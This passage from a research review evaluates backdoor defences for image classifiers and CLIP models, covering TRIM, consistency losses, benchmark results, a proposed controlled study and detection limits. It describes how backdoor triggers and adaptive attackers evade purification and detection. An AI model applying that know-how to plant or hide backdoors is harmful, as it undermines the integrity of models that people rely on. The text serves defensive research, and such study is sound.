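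The discussion covers the trigger family but not the training trigger, so it doesn't establish how far each defence reduced the effect of both. It also compares defences that change the model with defences that leave it unchanged. Showing that the benefit comes from reshaping features would require comparing these methods with other kinds of retraining that lower accuracy by the same amount.

Other evidence suggests that reshaping features has no general advantage. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a patch trigger still had an ASR of 100% after Feature Shift Tuning. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.78%, and SAU reduced it to 1.29% but lowered accuracy from 93.81% to 85.84%. The developers of Feature Shift Tuning had reported far lower ASRs on the same dataset, so its success must depend heavily on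 the settings or the attack. Because it can fail against the original trigger, it can't be relied on to protect against variants of that trigger.

### Removing suspicious regions from each image

A defence that does not learn any particular trigger could avoid the problem of trigger shift. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) present in *Beyond Small Patches*, takes this approach. It works at test time and needs only the model's predictions.

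TRIM uses a public segmentation model to divide each image into regions and skips those that cover more than about a quarter of the image, since they probably show the main object or the background. It fills in each remaining region to match its surroundings and runs the classifier again. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then fills in all the suspicious regions of the original image together and uses the classifier's prediction on the filled-in image. To save time, it stores the features of regions it has checked and reuses the result when a similar region appears.

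In this table, the last row is from ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the others are from CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR with TRIM | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.17% | 3.30% | 91.29% | 87.22% |
| Label-Consistent | 99.01% | 1.16% | 92.03% | 82.53% |
| Dynamic (varying patch) | 93.53% | 3.56% | 91.41% | 87.01% |
| Two triggers at once | 91.56% | 3.45% | 89.73% | 84.13% |
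| Trigger split into several parts | 88.21% | 2.03% | 86.45% | 84.56% |
| Input-aware (differs by image) | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.56% | 86.03% |
| Semantic (VSSC) | 91.61% | 5.13% | 84.17% | 78.73% |

Across the five attacks in the main comparison, the average ASR fell from 97.94% to 3.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.45% to 5.06% on ImageNet-10. The starting figure for ImageNet-10 is lower because of the dynamic attack, which had an ASR of 10.46% without a defence. Excluding that attack, the ImageNet-10 average fell from 95.45% to 4.85%.

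Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested a wide range of triggers, but they tested each model with the same kind of trigger used to poison it, so the results don't measure trigger shift in *Lilith*'s sense. TRIM doesn't use the training trigger, so an unseen patch should be no harder for it than a familiar one. Trigger shape is a more serious limit. The main comparison used 3×3-pixel triggers, apparently even for the Blended attack, which usually covers the whole image and leaves no small region to fill in.

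*Lilith*'s triggers would probably cause the same difficulty. Their mean squared change is 0.0033 and their largest change to any pixel value is about 0.106, on a scale from 0 to 1. Producing that average would require changing about 30% of the values if each changed by the maximum, and more if some changed by less, so the triggers are spread over much of the image.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge several other weaknesses in TRIM. Input-aware triggers kept an attack success rate of 16.34%, because they are hard to isolate and vary too much to match stored regions. When an image has two triggers, TRIM can miss the weaker one if the stronger one is enough to maintain the wrong prediction. TRIM is also slow, since filling in a region with an image generator takes about six seconds and an ImageNet-10 image has around 50 regions, although stored verdicts reduce the work over time.

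Clean accuracy also depends heavily on how similar regions must be for TRIM to reuse a verdict. In one test on ImageNet-10, accuracy was 73.1% with a similarity threshold of 0.95 and 24.9% with a threshold of 0.80, compared with 79.11% for the undefended model.

### Which variants a consistency loss can cover

A consistency loss trains the network to give the same output for a clean image and an altered copy. It acts directly on the backdoor only when the alteration activates the network's trigger detector, so the choice of alterations determines which trigger variants the loss covers. If the defender pastes small squares of varying colour and position into clean images, the network should become less responsive to many kinds of patch. This training does not directly reduce its response to a warp or a faint picture blended over the whole image.

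Singh and colleagues changed only the trigger's pattern and kept the method of inserting it the same. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR from 99.2% to 14.5% for a patch of random noise, but only from 99.8% to 62.3% for a striped patch. With whole-image triggers, the ASR fell from 99.4% to 19.5% for noise and from 85.7% to 48.7% for faint triangles. Adding stripes to the alterations, as described earlier, helped mainly against striped triggers.

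Changing each image at test time can also fail against some triggers. Li and colleagues flipped every image before classifying it, which reduced the ASR of a patch trigger from 100% to 1.1% but left that of the Label-Consistent attack at about 96%. Shrinking each image and padding its edges reduced the Label-Consistent ASR to 3.7%. They also found that attackers could evade such defences by randomly transforming the poisoned images during training, because the model then learns to respond to transformed triggers too.

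This suggests that applying a consistency loss to data that still contain poisoned images is risky. If a flipped trigger remains recognisable, the network can satisfy the loss by assigning both versions of the image to the attacker's class, which would make the backdoor respond to more variants of the trigger. An alteration that destroys the trigger is more likely to help, because the altered image looks clean and the ordinary training loss favours its true class.

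*Lilith*'s results suggest choosing alterations by their effect on the network's features rather than by how varied they look. An alteration whose features are close to those of the training trigger could weaken the response to a whole family of variants, while many visually different alterations might all fail to do so. A reconstructed trigger is a natural candidate because the defender already knows that it activates the backdoor. But when the backdoor responds to a wide set of triggers, the defender needs several reconstructions from different parts of that set.

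## Experiments that would show where the defences break down

Researchers have rarely tested the same defence on both unfamiliar images and unfamiliar triggers. Many tests also lack the controls needed to interpret a low attack success rate (ASR). One carefully designed study could settle several of the disputes in the earlier sections.

### What published evaluations leave out

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers. About 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Few papers tested clean-label attacks. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

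Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four network types, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0 to 20%. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. The ranking of the defences changed with the dataset. Neural attention distillation (NAD) did best overall on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it reduced clean accuracy to about 0.1%. Metasift, which acts before training, kept accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% on ImageNet with an attack success rate near zero, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was below 13%.

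The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and network types. The last column is the accuracy after the defence when nobody had poisoned the data.

| Defence | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% | Accuracy, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
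| Spectral Signatures (filters outliers) | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |

Without a defence, the unpoisoned networks averaged about 80% accuracy, and I-BAU halved this. A test on poisoned networks alone could not show how much of the lost accuracy was due to I-BAU and how much to the attack.

The poisoning rate also affected defences differently. A higher rate greatly helped the attacks against Metasift and Spectral Signatures, but not against NAD. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that more poisoned examples make a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. But Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors at high poisoning rates and mostly failed at low ones. A study that tests only one rate could support either conclusion about removal.

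Some of the attacks barely worked even without a defence. On ImageNet, the undefended attack success rate (ASR) of AdvDoor was at most 0.07%. Abad and colleagues left out such cases, but reporting only the ASR after the defence could have made the defences look successful. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. They used every defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what some can do.

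In all these runs, the test images came from the same dataset as the training images. Using three datasets therefore tests whether a defence works in three separate settings, but not whether it keeps working when the images change after training. None of the paper's 11 recommendations includes that test.

### A design that separates the three shifts

The study needs a setting in which a clean reference model really exists. A researcher could take a public CLIP model that is presumed clean, fine-tune copies of it on poisoned image-text pairs, and keep the original as the reference. The conditions would be:

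| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% |
| Training trigger | Patch; blended picture |
| Defence | None; ordinary fine-tuning; fine-tuning with the preservation loss, the consistency loss, or both |
| Defender's clean data | Same kind of images as in training; a different kind |
| Test images | Familiar photographs; the same photographs redrawn at three increasing strengths |
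| Test trigger | The original; a family of variants absent from training |

Two triggers, three poisoning rates above zero and five repeats give 30 poisoned models, and five unpoisoned models bring the total to 35. Each model has one undefended version and eight defended ones, which combine four kinds of fine-tuning with two kinds of clean data. That makes 315 models, about a ninth as many as the runs that Abad and colleagues completed, although a CLIP model takes more compute to train than a small classifier. The test images and test triggers add little compute because they require no further training.

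The design includes ordinary fine-tuning because Singh and colleagues argue that backdoors disappear when the weights move far enough in any direction. The researcher should choose its learning rate so that the weights move about as far as they do with the extra losses. Any remaining difference in ASR would then be due to those losses. VLOOD's ablation can't provide this comparison because its losses are part of an attack.

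The consistency loss should use alterations that resemble one trigger but not the other, for example small pasted squares but not blended pictures.

Redrawing the same photographs keeps the subject fixed while moving the style away from the training data. Liang and colleagues did this with an image generator, but only at medium strength. The researcher must add the trigger after the redrawing. Otherwise the generator would redraw the trigger too, mixing content shift with trigger shift. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features over two sets of images, can measure how far each redrawn set is from the training data.

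Factors other than visual distance also matter. CleanCLIP protected sketches as well as it did ordinary photographs, and it did worst on difficult photographs. The test should therefore include a set of difficult photographs, and the researcher should record how well the never-poisoned model recognises each set.

For trigger shift, the study can report the same two attack success rates that Feng and colleagues reported for *Lilith*. All of these tests should exclude images of the target class and count an attack as successful only when adding the trigger changes the prediction.

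### The surviving share

One way to combine the ASRs with and without a defence on the same images is

surviving share = ASR after the defence ÷ ASR without it

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Test images | Undefended ASR | Defended ASR | Reduction | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 1% | 98 points | 1% |
| Shifted | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 25% |

The defence stopped 99% of the attacks that would have succeeded on familiar images, but only three quarters of those on shifted ones. This difference is hard to see from the defended ASRs alone, because they are nearly the same for both kinds of image. The reduction in percentage points is also misleading, since an ASR that starts at 8% can't fall by more than eight points.

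The figure for shifted images is also less certain. With 500 images per test, the 2% and 8% are only 10 and 40 successes. If the tests are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the surviving share is 13% to 49% on shifted images, compared with 0.4% to 2.4% on familiar ones. The defence is clearly weaker on the shifted images in this example, but how much weaker is uncertain.

A never-poisoned model can change the result completely. Suppose that adding the trigger makes such a model choose the target class on 2% of shifted images, with or without the defence. The 2% that remained after the defence then needs no backdoor to explain it. Subtracting the control from both figures gives

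(2 − 2) ÷ (8 − 2) = 0

If the control figure is 0.5%, the surviving share is 1.5 ÷ 7.5, or 20%. Lukas and Kerschbaum also subtract a baseline from ASR, but their baseline is the rate at which the true label is the target. Subtracting it corrects for images of the target class but not for the model's ordinary mistakes.

A sensible rule would be to draw conclusions about a defence only where the undefended model's ASR is at least 50%, and otherwise to switch to a trigger that still works under the shift. The exact threshold is a judgement call, but the researcher should set it before seeing the results.

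Even a reliable surviving share doesn't explain why a defence is weaker on some images. Raw scores can separate the possible causes. For each image, the researcher records the margin between the true class and the target class, with and without the trigger:

margin without the trigger = a

margin without the trigger − margin with it = v·t

As in the two-class example, a is the evidence from the image's content and v·t is the trigger's effect. If content shift mainly lowers a, the images have become harder to recognise, while a drop in v·t in the undefended model means the trigger has become harder to detect. A defence that removes the backdoor should lower v·t to its value in a never-poisoned model, even on images where the ASR was already zero. Real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but both margins are easy to measure.

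### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that a defended model resists the trigger on all 512 test images. If its true ASR is p and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)⁵¹². The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)⁵¹² = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/512) ≈ 0.0058

If an attack succeeds on none of about 500 test images, we can rule out only attack success rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. This limit applies to the zeros that Yang and colleagues report for OrthoPurify, which appear to come from tests of that size. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no successes.

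Zero successes against a defended model are even weaker evidence that the defence works if the attack rarely succeeded without it. Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) with the defence could still be 0.6%. That would be about 0.6% of the attack's original success if the undefended ASR was 99%, but about 7% if it was 8%.

These limits apply to one trained model, and testing more images on it doesn't show how well the defence would work on the next model. If a defence works on all five models in a set of repeats, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, on the share of such models where it would fail. This is a strong reason to use computing time for more repeats, especially given the variation that Abad and colleagues found.

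### Results that would count against each view

The earlier sections described several views of how these defences work. Each makes a prediction that the study could contradict:

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Matching a clean reference removes the backdoor | The preservation loss does no better than ordinary fine-tuning that moves the weights equally far |
| Defences only suppress the backdoor | Defended models relearn it no faster than never-poisoned ones |
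| Any large movement of the weights is enough | One of the losses lowers ASR much further at the same distance |
| A consistency loss works only on triggers that resemble its alterations | It weakens the blended backdoor as much as the patch |
| Mismatched clean data cost only accuracy | The surviving share is higher with mismatched data |

The combined condition would show whether the losses work better together than separately. The preservation loss might restore accuracy lost to the consistency loss, as the contrastive loss does in CleanCLIP. It might also preserve features that the consistency loss has to change, and the combination would then do worse than the consistency loss alone.

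**Relearning.** The researcher would adapt the relearning test that Min and colleagues used, measuring how many poisoned examples it takes to bring each defended model's ASR to 50%. If a defended model needs 10 examples and a never-poisoned model needs 100, much of the backdoor has survived. The never-poisoned model should first go through the same defence, because a defence might make any model quicker or slower to learn a trigger.

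As a second control, the researcher can train one copy of the same defended model on its old trigger and another copy on a trigger it has never seen. Faster learning of the old trigger would suggest that some of the original backdoor remains, unless that trigger is simply easier to learn. To rule this out, the researcher should originally backdoor half the models with one trigger and half with the other.

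This test bears most directly on the dispute over whether defences remove backdoors or only suppress them. The backdoor existence coefficient from Zhu and colleagues' re-activation study would be a useful addition, but fast relearning is better evidence that any remnant of the backdoor matters in practice.

**A poisoned reference.** The researcher would repeat the preservation condition with two other reference models, one with the same trigger and target as the suspect model and one with a different trigger. In the two-class example, a reference with the same backdoor has no effect on the trigger weight. If the defence removes the backdoor as well with the same-backdoor reference as with a clean one, the reference's clean behaviour can't be the cause, and the movement of the weights would be a more likely explanation.

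The reference with a different trigger should still help against the suspect model's trigger. But the defended model could pick up the reference's own backdoor, especially with mismatched data, so the researcher has to test both triggers. The consistency loss uses no reference, so it provides a useful comparison.

The study also needs an adaptive attacker, who could train the backdoor with the same contrastive and within-modality losses that the defence uses. Bansal and colleagues found that a backdoor trained this way kept a high attack success rate. A defence that removes ordinary backdoors but not these relies on the attacker not knowing about it.

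### What no test can establish

In this study the researcher installed the backdoor and knows the trigger. A buyer checking a downloaded model for any backdoor faces a much harder problem. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can solve it in full generality.

They assume that the N training examples are independent draws from one distribution. In the clean case, this distribution is P₀. In the poisoned case, each example comes from a backdoor distribution P_b with some fixed probability, and otherwise from P₀. The detector receives the trained model and additional clean examples, and must decide which case applies. Its error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so guessing gives an error of one half.

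The two distributions must also be far apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. The theorem requires it to be at least 1 − β, where β can be small, so the poisoned examples may look very different from clean ones.

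The detector must keep its error at or below a level α for every pair of distributions that meets this condition. If infinitely many different examples are possible, no detector can do better than guessing on all pairs. If only K are possible and K is large, the training set must contain at least roughly

√( β × K × ln(1 / 2α) )

examples. For CIFAR-10, K is 256³⁰⁷², since each image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the required number has nearly 3,700 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. More clean examples don't help, because the bound holds even for a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly and sees the whole training set. Reliable detection is possible when K is small enough, as in some small tables of data.

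Backdoor detection is easier when the detector has the training set. It then becomes an out-of-distribution detection problem, because the detector has to decide whether the training examples come from the same distribution as its clean ones. Pichler and colleagues prove that if this problem is learnable for a given set of possible distributions, a detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b. Restricting the attacks and data that a detector has to handle can therefore make detection possible.

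Pichler and colleagues call the search for a universal detector "an exercise in futility". That is fair for a detector that must work against every attack on every kind of data, but we can infer little from their theorem about how well a particular detector works on photographs. The theorem covers the worst case over all distributions, including ones unlike any real set of images. It implies that every detector fails on some combination of data and attack, but an attacker might never encounter or want that combination.

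The theorem also covers only detection, so it does not rule out removing backdoors by purifying every model without first deciding which ones have them. But confirming that no backdoor is left is again a detection problem. The proposed study could show that a known trigger and its tested variants no longer work, but it could not rule out other triggers that still do.

### Probing a model with unfamiliar images

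*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, a detector that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the idea that poisoning leaves blind spots, regions where a model gives confident answers to images unlike its training data.

TRODO heavily distorts clean images to make them unfamiliar to the model. A clean classifier with ten classes should give each class a probability of about 10% on such an image. TRODO then searches for a small change to the image that raises the highest class probability as far as possible. The model's score is the average rise over many images. TRODO uses a separate classifier known to be clean to set the size of the permitted change and the threshold for an alarm. It reports a backdoor if the suspect model's score exceeds that threshold.

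Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on classifiers for five datasets, with eight attacks and equal numbers of poisoned and clean models. For backdoors with a single target class, it correctly classified 90.7% of models with some clean training data and 79.4% with none. On the latest round of TrojAI, a public benchmark for backdoor detection, its accuracy was only 61.3%, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. Against attackers who trained their models to hide the signal, accuracy fell to 85.3% for a single target class and 75.9% when the target depended on the image's true class.

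TRODO's accuracy of 90.7% is less useful than it sounds if backdoors are rare. If one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, and TRODO were equally accurate on poisoned and clean models, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. It could still help a company decide which models to examine more closely.

TRODO's accuracy depended a good deal on the choice of probe images. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, it was 96.8% with STL-10, a set of similar everyday objects, and 78.7% with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The FID from CIFAR-10 was 76 for STL-10 and 145 for Fashion-MNIST. Images close to the training data generally worked better, probably because they lie nearer to the boundaries between the model's classes. Researchers who use such probes should therefore report their distance from the training data, as they should for the test images.

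In another experiment relevant to content shift, they put the real triggers on images very far from the training data, including random noise, and the poisoned models became much more confident. The competition explanation is consistent with both this result and Liang and colleagues' apparently conflicting one, in which a patch learned from restyled pictures mostly failed on photographs. Noise contains almost no evidence for any class, so even a weakly detected trigger is enough to make the model confident.

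The proposed study could use this to look for weakened backdoors. It would put the known trigger on noise images and measure how much the trigger raises the target class's probability in the defended model, compared with a never-poisoned model after the same defence. A backdoor too weak to change a photograph's label might still be detectable on noise images. Mirzaei and colleagues' benchmark included poisoned and clean classifiers but no purified ones, so it is unknown whether purification lowers TRODO's score to a clean model's level.
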